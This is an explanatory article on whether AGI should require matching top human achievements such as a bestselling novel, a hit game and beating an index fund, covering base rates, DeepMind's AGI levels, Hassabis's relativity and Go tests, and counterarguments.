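# Can AI match the full range of top human achievements? Bestselling novels, hit games and beating index funds as a test of general capability

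## The feats and what counts as matching them

The full-range standard requires an AI system to match the best human results across many different fields, not just some of them. People mostly state it through examples, and three recur: writing a bestselling novel, making a hit video game, and consistently beating an index fund (a low-cost fund that holds a whole market, such as the 500 large US companies in the S&P 500). The standard usually comes up in arguments over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad, human-level ability, though writers disagree about which humans and how broad. Saying that AI can do all three feats is a joint claim, which fails if any part of it fails.

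The terms of the claim are vague. A "bestseller" can mean a few thousand copies sold in a slow week or a million in a year, and "AI did it" can mean anything from a chatbot that corrected the punctuation to a program that worked without human help. Knowing the base rate of each feat, the share of attempts that succeed, also helps show how hard it is for anyone, human or machine.

### Older lists of things machines cannot do

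In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture called *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and also know that it had written it. Jefferson was asking for a work of art and, separately, for thoughts and emotions to have caused it.

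Alan Turing, who worked at the same university, replied in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He pointed out that nobody can check the inner cause in other people either. People credit one another with thought because of how they talk, and he suggested examining the machine on its sonnet in the same way, for instance by asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". He then took up a wider set of objections of the form "you will never make a machine do X", and listed examples people gave at the time, including being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one narrow job each and had very little memory. He considered some of these objections to be Jefferson's in disguise, because when someone explains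 how a machine could do the thing, the objector answers that a mechanical method is too base to count.

Today's list keeps Jefferson's requirement that a machine produce something but drops his requirement that it feel emotion, which fits how most researchers now define AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, reviewed nine definitions and concluded that a good one should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. The review covers two modern successors to Turing's list. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Suleyman's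 test is the most similar to the three feats because a market determines the result. Morris and colleagues liked its realism but criticized it as narrow. They said that failing some of Marcus's tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but that passing all of them might not show that it is one.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents that take many steps on a computer without a person approving each one. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have proved some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics, but none of this work had to attract buyers or earn investment returns.

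### What the claim could mean

Matching all three feats is evidence of generality only if one system does it. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, beats every human scientist at that single task, so Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman but narrow. Similarly, a novel-writing product, a game-building product and a trading program could together cover all three feats without any of them being general. The line between one system and several is blurry, because a modern AI product combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and working procedure. A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing the whole assembly, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the pieces. It acknowledges that the same model then looks more intelligent inside a better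 scaffold. One system should therefore mean the same model with the same general-purpose scaffold for all three feats. Rebuilding the scaffold for each feat would amount to using several systems.

A feat is feasible if a system could do it at reasonable cost when someone tried, and achieved if someone has tried and succeeded and there is a record. Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to rest on potential, because they argue that deployment brings in legal and social hurdles unrelated to capability. That is sensible for a mathematics exam but suits these three feats badly. Novels and games have to sell, so no laboratory can establish that a manuscript is a bestseller, and a 20-year investment record takes 20 years. Arguments for feasibility must therefore rely on proxies, such as readers' blind comparisons of texts, or backtests, which simulate how a trading method would have done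 on past data. The forecasting site Metaculus (2022), in *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times*, instead asked for the date when such a book would first appear among the newspaper's bestsellers.

That question also requires only one book. In the popular list, "consistently" applies only to beating the index fund, so one bestseller and one hit game would be enough. The difference between one success and several is mostly a matter of years for a human author, but it matters more for a machine, because a system that can write 10,000 novels in a month may produce one bestseller through volume alone. Burnell and colleagues note that even on ordinary test items, the same system can give wildly different results from one run to the next, especially on complex tasks with many steps. A report of one success is therefore weak evidence of capability unless it includes the number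 of attempts.

Human involvement is how much people choose, prompt, edit, finance or market what the AI produces. Morris and colleagues' scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool (a person controls the task and delegates the tedious parts), a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads with human guidance, to a fully autonomous agent. Requiring an AI to work alone is stricter than the standard applied to human authors. A novelist with a big publisher has an agent, an editor, a cover designer and a publicity budget, and is still considered the author of the book. A fair comparison gives both sides the same help. Burnell and colleagues require this for tools, so the people in the comparison group get any tool the machine is allowed to use.

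Four choices with two answers each make sixteen different claims. The weakest is that several systems, with plenty of human help, could each manage one of the feats once if somebody paid for the attempt. The strongest is that a single system has done all three repeatedly, unaided and on the public record. Two people can disagree about "whether AI can do it" while each is right about the version they have in mind.

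### A bestselling novel

The most prestigious bestseller list in the United States is that of *The New York Times*. According to the newspaper's description of its method, relayed by the research blog beSpacific, it ranks books by the previous week's sales, Sunday to Saturday, using data from tens of thousands of storefronts and online retailers. It keeps secret which shops it uses so that authors and publishers cannot target them. In *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026), Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees the list's standards, says that his staff collect data on the majority of US book sales and then analyse them to pick out "organic demand". The ranking therefore depends on editorial judgement as well as sales counts. The Hustle's *The murky math of the New York Times bestsellers list* compares the list with that of *USA Today* and shows that the two newspapers'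 counts can differ.

People have gamed the *Times* bestseller list for as long as it has existed. Horowitz-Ghazi recounts how the novelist Jacqueline Susann worked out in 1966 which shops reported to the *Times*, then sent her readers to them and bought copies there herself. In 1995 a business book's authors were found to have hired a firm to buy copies in bulk, and the *Times* began printing a dagger beside titles with bulk purchases. An AI system with a large enough budget could buy its way onto the list without writing anything people want to read, so a sound definition of a bestseller should exclude titles with a dagger and any book whose backers bought copies themselves.

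The *Times* publishes no sales threshold, and no fixed one could exist, since a book's rank depends on what else sold that week. *Success in Books* (Yucesoy, Barabási and colleagues, 2018), which analysed the hardcover lists from 2008 to 2016, estimates that fiction needed very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 sales in a week, depending on the season. Those numbers are modest, but the feat is rare because so many books compete. The same group estimates that fewer than 500 of about 100,000 new US hardcovers a year reached the list.

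That rate is about a decade old, but the size of the list limits how much it can change. The hardcover fiction list has 15 places, so at most 780 novels can appear on it in 52 weeks, and far fewer do because popular books stay on for weeks. The number of books published is much less stable. Bowker, the agency that issues book identifiers in the US, has counted more than two million self-published titles in a single year, and 500 bestsellers would be 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of that total. Neither figure includes manuscripts that authors never finished or never sold.

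### A hit game

Games have better public numbers because most PC games sell through one online store, Valve's Steam, where outsiders can track activity. How To Market Game's *What the hell happened in 2025* (2026), an annual survey for independent developers, defines a hit as a game with at least 1,000 customer reviews, which it associates with revenue of $150,000 or more. It uses this threshold because a developer's own marketing can bring in about 150 reviews, but to reach 1,000, a game has to be liked enough by players for Steam's recommendation software to show it to others.

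By that measure, 608 of the 20,282 games released on Steam in 2025 were hits, or 2.99%. The share was 2.74% in 2022 and 2.44% in 2024, so the odds held steady while the number of releases grew by almost two thirds. The count dates from 4 January 2026, so games released in December had little time to qualify. The odds also vary widely by genre. About 21% of open-world survival games were hits (15 of 72), against 0.34% of puzzle games and 0.18% of two-dimensional platform games, though the genre totals are estimates based on developers' unreliable tags. Choosing the right genre therefore improves the chances of a hit, whether a person or an AI makes the game.

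Revenue gives a similar picture. Valve announced in March 2026 that 5,863 games had earned more than $100,000 on Steam during 2025 and 2,395 had earned more than $500,000, but those totals include older games that were still selling. In *What Steam's 2026 biz update tells us about the ecosystem*, Carless (2026) used his own company's data to estimate that about 1,700 of the year's new releases (8.5%) passed $100,000 and about 600 (3%) passed $500,000. The number that passed $500,000 is close to the number that reached 1,000 reviews, which suggests that 1,000 reviews corresponds to revenue nearer $500,000 than $150,000. How To Market A Game acknowledges that many games earn $150,000 with only 500 reviews. PC Gamer's *With over 13,000 new games on Steam this year so far* (2025) reported an estimate that around 40% of the year's releases had not yet earned back the $100 that Valve charges to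 list a game.

All of these numbers come from the games trade, which is asking whether a small studio can make a living. Most people who say "hit game" mean something much bigger. The Pokémon game *Pokopia*, which Carless mentions in the same newsletter, had already sold 2.2 million copies. If the claim is about games on that scale, a base rate of 3% is far too high.

### Consistently beating an index fund

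An active fund employs people to pick investments to try to earn more than the market. Its excess return, which professionals call alpha, is what it earns above its benchmark after costs and for the same amount of risk. The adjustment for risk matters because a fund can beat the S&P 500 in a rising market just by holding riskier shares, but it will then fall further when prices drop.

"Consistently" has at least three possible meanings. It could mean beating the index every year, though hardly anyone in the industry proposes that. The usual measure is beating it in total over a long period. The strictest sensible version is beating it by a margin too large to put down to luck. Suppose a manager's skill adds an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap to the index has a standard deviation of 6 points. After T years, the standard error of the average gap is 6/√T. A common bar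 for ruling out chance is twice the standard error, and an average gap of 2 points reaches it when 2 = 2 × 6/√T, or T = 36. A valuable skill could therefore take most of a career to show up in the record. A reasonable compromise is to require beating the index in total over 15 or 20 years, with the period and the benchmark fixed in advance.

The standard source of base rates is SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active), a scorecard that the index company S&P Dow Jones Indices has published since 2002. The latest edition, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), reports that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, after 79% did so in 2025. *Measuring the Managers* (2026), a commentary on the same company's Indexology Blog, reports that most such funds beat the index in only three of 25 individual years.

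Fund managers do much worse over longer periods. Over 20 years, 95.0% of US domestic share funds did worse than the S&P 1500, a broad index of large, medium and small US companies, according to *Active Management's Persistent Failure*, Swedroe's summary of the scorecard for the end of 2025. After adjustment for risk, 97.7% did worse. Even in the best of the 18 domestic categories, growth funds that buy medium-sized companies, 86.8% underperformed. Over 15 years, 95.6% of global funds trailed their index. The base rate for a professional fund beating its index over 20 years is thus about one in 20, or one in 43 after adjustment for risk. On the strictest definition, which rules out chance, Swedroe puts the share of successful funds below 2%.

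These percentages depend on how S&P counts. It treats a fund that closes before the period ends as a failure, and only 47.3% of domestic funds lasted the 20 years. Leaving out closed funds would overstate managers' success, so the rule is sound for judging a manager's chances at the outset. The percentages are less useful for judging how investors' money fared, because a tiny fund counts as much as a giant one. *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a draft paper in which Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue for that reason that the scorecard understates active managers' performance, and consider the share of assets instead of the share of funds. The objection has some force, but in Swedroe's figures domestic funds still trailed the index by 1.47% when larger funds counted for more, compared with 2.59% when every fund counted equally. A different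 study, reported in InvestmentNews's *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026), found that fewer than 1% of the funds that buy large, fast-growing US companies had survived and beaten their passive rivals over 20 years.

Doing well one year is also weak evidence that a fund will do well the next. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that none of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2022 stayed there through 2023 and 2024. Chance alone would have kept a quarter of a quarter of them there, or 6.25%. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found somewhat more persistence than in previous years but still called it fleeting.

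### Which humans

The meaning of "as good as a human" depends on which human is used for comparison. Four human reference points are in common use, and the three feats look quite different depending on which one is chosen.

| Reference point | Novel | Game | Investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | A readable short story, probably no novel at all | A simple game made with a beginner's kit | Average savings decisions |
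| A working professional | A novel that a publisher buys | A finished game that sells some copies | A fund that, more often than not, trails the index |
| The best living person in the field | Bestsellers over a whole career | A game that millions buy | Decades of excess return |
| The best person in every field at once | As above | As above | As above, by the same system |

An AI that matched the typical professional fund manager would lose to the index, so consistently beating the index is a standard well above professional level. So is producing a hit game or a bestseller. No one meets the standard in the bottom row of the table, because no single person leads in all three fields, let alone in every other field.

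*Levels of AGI* is the best-known attempt to put numbers on the human reference point. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so English prose is judged against that of people fluent in English. A system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of that group, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th and Superhuman if it outperforms everybody. The level below Competent is Emerging, which means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. They placed ChatGPT and its rivals at this level in September 2023.

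The base rates above roughly place the feats on this scale. A book in the top half per cent of new hardcovers would be at Virtuoso level, while a game in the top 3% or a fund in the top 5% over 20 years would be at Expert level. This translation is crude because it ranks products rather than people, and a product's rank reflects luck as well as skill. It still shows that the three feats differ in difficulty. A larger mismatch is that the levels require a given standard on *most* cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the eventual pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are also uneven and still generally intelligent. A system could therefore earn the Virtuoso rating and fail at all three feats.

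DeepMind has since revised the scheme. By the paper's September 2025 version, "Virtuoso" had become "Exceptional", but the threshold was still the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues present their March 2026 paper as building on the levels, but it makes larger changes. It replaces the open-ended range of tasks with ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning, planning and social understanding, and skilled adults with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the sample's median on all ten matches at least half of those people in every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches nearly all of them.

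Other recent definitions also sit near the top of the table. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outdo large groups of experts at virtually everything, a higher bar than even the bottom row. The best living novelist, game designer or investor falls in the wide gap between the median adult and those groups of experts. A representative sample of adults is unlikely to include such people. If one adult in 100,000 has written a bestselling novel, a study of 1,000 adults would have about a 1% chance of including even one of them. Burnell and colleagues concede that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and say that even a system at the 99th percentile in every area would need further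 scrutiny.

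## The case for requiring the full range of top achievements

The best-known supporter of the full-range standard is Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and CEO of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. He argues that the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and so the only proof that general intelligence can exist. He concludes that an AGI must be able to do whatever human brains have done, including their rarest and best achievements.

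He put this most bluntly at Davos in January 2026, in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, published as *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. By his definition, an AGI has to show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". In science, it must be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, or a new theory of physics on the scale of Einstein's general relativity, as well as solve problems that others have set. In art, it must create a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, rather than a pastiche of existing work. It must also control a body as well as elite athletes do. He thought the systems available at the time were nowhere near this, however many Erdős problems (puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) they solved. AI has since proved much more famous conjectures, but people had posed those too, so his distinction still applies.

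Hassabis was partly defending the term AGI. Kantrowitz had told him that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, considered it poorly defined and wished everyone would agree that we had already passed it. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". His remark about pastiche suggests a better reason for a high bar. A model that has read millions of novels can produce a passable one by recombining them, and a reader may not be able to tell recombination from invention. Work that founds a genre has no close predecessor to copy, so it is better evidence of what people mean by originality.

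Hassabis's examples overlap only partly with the popular list of feats. A formulaic thriller can top the bestseller list and still be pastiche, and a new kind of painting may find no buyers for decades. Someone who accepts his argument should therefore care more about the best novels and games than the best-selling ones.

### The relativity test and the Go test

Hassabis has proposed two tests of invention. He described one at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported it as the "Einstein Test". Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Another version uses a 1901 cutoff and tests for special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

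The cutoff has to apply to the training itself. Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 does not reliably remove what it learned about later events, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out. Developers must therefore collect text from before the date, remove anything later that has slipped in, and train a new model from scratch. They must then teach it to answer questions without using modern conversations as examples. After these steps, they can present the physics of the day and ask for an explanation, but someone still has to judge the answers.

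The cutoff year affects how much work is left to do. A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. It would still have to find that curved geometry describes gravity and work out the equations. This took Einstein years, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics. For a fair comparison, the model should also get a long working period and a knowledgeable colleague who does not know the answer.

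General relativity is a good target because so few observations pointed to it. In the position paper *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of DeepMind starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. He argues that language models have mastered induction (finding patterns in many examples) and are quickly learning deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction (proposing a new explanation). On his view, a system that learns by compressing large amounts of data would have been stuck in 1911, without general relativity, because there was hardly any relevant data to compress.

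The record in physics is consistent with that. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. For AI, they list protein structures and weather forecasts as solutions, and a formula for the concentration of dark matter as a law. They put a question mark in the column for frameworks, where general relativity belongs. But they attribute this pattern partly to incentives, since the field rewards accurate prediction more than theories people can understand. The question mark may therefore reflect what people have tried to build as well as what AI can do.

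Hassabis's other test is to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol and played moves that professionals had not thought of in centuries of play. In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said he had been waiting for an AI to produce something new like this, but that there are higher levels of creativity. AlphaGo would not pass his test, because it found new strategies in a game that people had invented.

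This test needs no historical text, so anyone could run it today. A system would propose rules, and programs could play the game against themselves millions of times to check that it does not end in easy draws and that better players keep finding ways to improve. Elegance is harder to judge. Go earned its reputation over more than 2,000 years, and experts given a few months with a new game could only guess whether people would still want to play it in a century. No record names Go's inventor, so we don't know whether any one person ever did what the test requires.

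### Attempts with models of old text

Several groups have built models for experiments like the relativity test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*, describes the most direct attempt. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it the thought experiment about the lift and observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

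The model mostly failed. Its output was plausible period physics but showed no grasp of how the phenomena were related. Its best answer was on the photoelectric effect, where it wrote that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets, but the model did not develop the idea. The near miss is also weak evidence because it may be a selection effect. The judges know which answer they want, and one of many vague outputs is likely to resemble it. The lift was also a generous hint, because thinking of it was one of Einstein's main steps.

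The largest documented model of this type is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* quotes Hassabis's question about general relativity, but talkie can't be used to answer it because the theory was already 15 years old by 1930. It could in principle be tested on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

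Levine and colleagues tried something similar with computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed their models a few Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some of the problems, and larger models solved more, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models did generalise beyond their training text, but this is far from producing a new theory of gravity.

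It was difficult to keep later knowledge out of talkie. The model had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because old books can carry modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong dates. 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Later knowledge could also enter through the conversational training, in which Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to grade talkie's replies and chat with it. If a model like this produced relativity, the experimenters would first have to rule out that it had been trained on text about the theory.

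TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, has a more suitable cutoff date of 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built the model and a set of 2,344 historical events, which they use to check its historical knowledge and whether any of that knowledge postdates the cutoff. Any credible relativity test needs such checks first.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence of what the strongest systems could do. The shortage of old text makes it hard to train larger ones. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but a 1911 cutoff leaves less. With present training methods, a model trained only on text from before the cutoff cannot be as capable as the best models of 2026, so the test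 mostly measures how much a system can learn from limited text.

Hassabis could reply that this is a fair thing to measure. A person who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would read about 900 million words in 20 years. Talkie's training text is more than 200 times as long. Einstein made his discoveries after reading less than that, though he could also see and handle objects and had a physics education.

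Experiments with modern data have had mixed results. 张 describes one by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. Mullainathan was more impressed when an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in May 2026. He called that a genuine conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions, although it still drew its ideas from the existing literature. Zahavy's claim that language models cannot jump at all therefore looks too strong for mathematics, though there is still no counterexample in physics.

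### Similar standards from Amodei and the forecasters

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set a comparable bar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoids the term AGI and instead describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It would have no body but could direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He does not require that the novels sell.

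The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines "top-expert-dominating AI" as an AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group ranks superintelligence as a higher level.

| | Compared with | Range | Physical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The greatest scientists, artists and athletes | Everything humans can do | Required |
| Amodei | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Not required |
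| AI Futures Project | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Not required |

Under a definition that says "all", an AI that could do everything except beat an index fund would not qualify. Under one that says "virtually all" or "most", investing could be a permitted exception, as it could under DeepMind's levels of AGI. A council led by Benjamin Larsen of the World Economic Forum has a much looser working definition, which requires only human-like cognitive function in a range of digital settings.

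### The argument from copying

An AI model's skill can be copied, unlike a human expert's. When a surgeon retires, somebody else has to spend 15 years learning the trade. A model's skill is in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run as many copies as they have computers for. Amodei's powerful AI would run as millions of copies that could work separately or together, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

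One argument for the full-range standard does not depend on brains. Human societies reach a high level in many fields because different people specialise. The best novelist does not need to manage money, because a publisher and a pension fund can hire different people. A model that is copied into all of these jobs at once competes in each with the person who would otherwise have done it. On this view, the model needs to be at least as good as the best person in each field, even though no single human could do every job.

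The argument from copying supports testing a broad range of work, but it supports a top-level standard only for fields such as books, games and physics, not for work in general. Most employers hire a competent person at a price they can pay rather than the best in the world, and a model that matched ordinary accountants, nurses and programmers would change the economy without equalling the best of any of them. The best person is the natural comparison only where one person's work can serve everybody. This is true of novels and games, since a reader can buy the best thriller for about the same price as the tenth best, and of scientific discoveries.

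Copying is also less useful where places or opportunities are limited, so what one copy can do is a poor guide to what many can do together. A million copies of a brilliant novelist would still compete for 15 places on the hardcover fiction list. If a million copies of a brilliant investor all saw the same underpriced shares, their buying would push the price up until the shares were no longer underpriced.

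The largest gap in the argument concerns experience. A top investor or game designer has learned from years of results, and much of that knowledge is never written down. Copies of a model could collect such experience in parallel, one in a studio and another at a fund. But as each copy learned, it would change, and the copies would stop being one system unless someone combined what they had learned in a single set of weights. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that no one had yet solved continual learning, meaning a model that keeps changing as it gains experience. Copies can keep notes in files or a scaffold's memory, but this is only a partial solution. Until there is a fuller one, copying reproduces what a model knew at the end of its training, which is not enough to meet the full-range standard.

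### What the brain proves

Kantrowitz objected to Hassabis that a system with all these abilities would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done each of these things: "It's rare, but it's possible with the human brain architecture." He reserves the term "superintelligence" for things no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging directly into weather satellites.

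History shows that some human brain could do each feat on the list, but not that any one brain could do them all. Einstein played the violin but did not compose like Mozart, and Mozart made no contribution to physics. If the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, then nothing yet proves that one system can reach the top in every field, though it may well be possible.

The argument avoids this problem if "architecture" means a general design and its way of learning, and the standard applies to that. In people, the general design develops into a physicist or a composer depending on genes, upbringing and decades of practice. An AI design would meet the standard if initially identical copies could each reach the top of a different field after enough specialised experience, without engineers rebuilding the system for each one. AlphaFold would not count, because DeepMind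 built it for proteins.

Some of Hassabis's own remarks fit this reading. He told Kantrowitz that the "general" in AGI means general learning, the ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain, and that the system must "potentially" be able to do top creative work in all of them. In other remarks he sets a higher bar for a single system. At Stanford he recalled the 1997 match between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue. He said he had been more impressed by Kasparov, whose brain competed with a supercomputer and could also speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics. But Kasparov reached the top in one field and was capable in many others, while the full-range standard requires top achievement in every field.

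A supporter can still say that machines escape the limits that force people to specialise. A person takes perhaps 10 or 20 years to reach the top of a field, so a working life has room for two or three attempts. A machine with the same ability to learn could study every field at once and would not forget the first while practising the fifth. This is a reasonable prediction about engineering, and current models already know more subjects than any person does. But it concerns what a general learner would go on to achieve, and a system could be a general learner before achieving any of it. The argument from the brain therefore justifies requiring the capacity to reach the top of any field. Requiring that one system has already reached the top of every field needs a further argument, and the fact that machines can be copied provides one only for some kinds of work. People who think general intelligence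 needs far less than either of these also reject the requirement for top-level ability.

### Forecasting under this standard

Under the strict standard, the date of AGI depends on the slowest item on the list. If AI could write a great novel in 2027 and design a great game in 2028, but produced no new physics until 2040, the date of AGI would be 2040. Rapid progress in programming or mathematics should therefore change the forecast only a little, unless it also speeds up the slowest field. A public bet between Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage has the same structure because it combines several demanding tasks.

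Hassabis's dates are early for such a demanding definition. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to 10 years away, which means 2031 to 2036. In a conversation McDowell published in June, he said 2030, give or take a year. He did not restate the Picasso and Einstein requirements when he gave the 2030 estimate, so it is unclear whether he had become more optimistic or was using a looser definition of AGI. Forecasters who combine his dates with someone else's definition, or his definition with someone else's dates, will get the wrong answer.

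A high bar also separates the date of AGI from the date when AI starts to matter. Hassabis said in the same conversation that agents had become useful in people's work that year, but that AGI was still several years away. Under his definition, AI could take over a large share of paid work before it qualified as AGI. A government that waited for AI to match the full range of top achievements before preparing for job losses could prepare too late.

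It would also take years to find out whether an AI can beat index funds. A system that starts investing in January 2027 cannot complete a 15-year record before the end of 2041, however good it is.

Under the architecture reading, forecasters would instead estimate when a general-purpose model will be able to start as a beginner in an unfamiliar field, practise, and become as good as the best people in it. Developers could test this one field at a time, using fresh copies of the same model. Progress on continual learning would be better evidence for this forecast than another solved conjecture.

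## The case that no general intelligence needs to do all of this

Very few people write a bestselling novel, make a hit game, or beat an index fund over 20 years. Yet the billions of people who do none of these things are generally intelligent, if anything is. So general intelligence doesn't require these achievements, and a machine could have it while failing at all three.

This argument needs only one generally intelligent person who could not do all three, so it would still hold if someone had written a bestselling novel, designed a hit game and run a fund that beat the index. It also rules out many other proposed requirements, such as winning a mathematics medal or learning to conduct an orchestra, because plenty of intelligent people could not do those things. It does not rule out requiring things that nearly every adult does, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. It also leaves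 open whether doing all three would be good evidence of general intelligence.

A critic can object that people may not be generally intelligent either, or that a person who has never written a bestseller may still have the relevant ability because she could have learned to write one.

### The *Nature* commentary

The best-known version of the argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, answered yes. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They wanted both breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those areas).

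Writing for the University of California, Johnson argues that a system can be generally intelligent even if it makes mistakes, as experts do in their own subjects, or works quite differently from a human brain. In Johnson's view, it also does not have to surpass people, which would make it a superintelligence, or master every cognitive task, because no individual has. This last point counts against requiring AI to match the full range of top human achievements. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too" (large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots).

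They also argue that people set the bar higher because industry leaders judge AI by whether it will make money, and so demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person. Beating an index fund is a good example of such a demand.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside anyone's head. Chen and colleagues judge machines the same way, sorting the evidence into three tiers instead of proposing a single test.

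| Tier | What it takes | Their verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

The evidence for the Turing-test tier is strong. In a March 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The evidence for the expert tier is more uneven. Examiners can mark answers to Olympiad and PhD-level problems, but there is no agreed exam for "competent creative and practical reasoning", the part of the tier closest to writing novels, designing games and investing. Competence in those fields is also far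 below what it takes to produce a bestseller or a hit.

The method also leaves ordinary abilities untested. When a teenager wins an olympiad medal, we assume she can also follow a film and remember the plot the next day, because nearly everyone who can win a medal can do these things. We can't assume the same of a language model that wins one, so its ordinary abilities need separate tests.

### Mathematics and the superhuman tier

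By December 2026, AI had come much closer to the superhuman tier, at least in mathematics. The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Levent Alpöge produced a proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Very few people have solved a problem of that standing.

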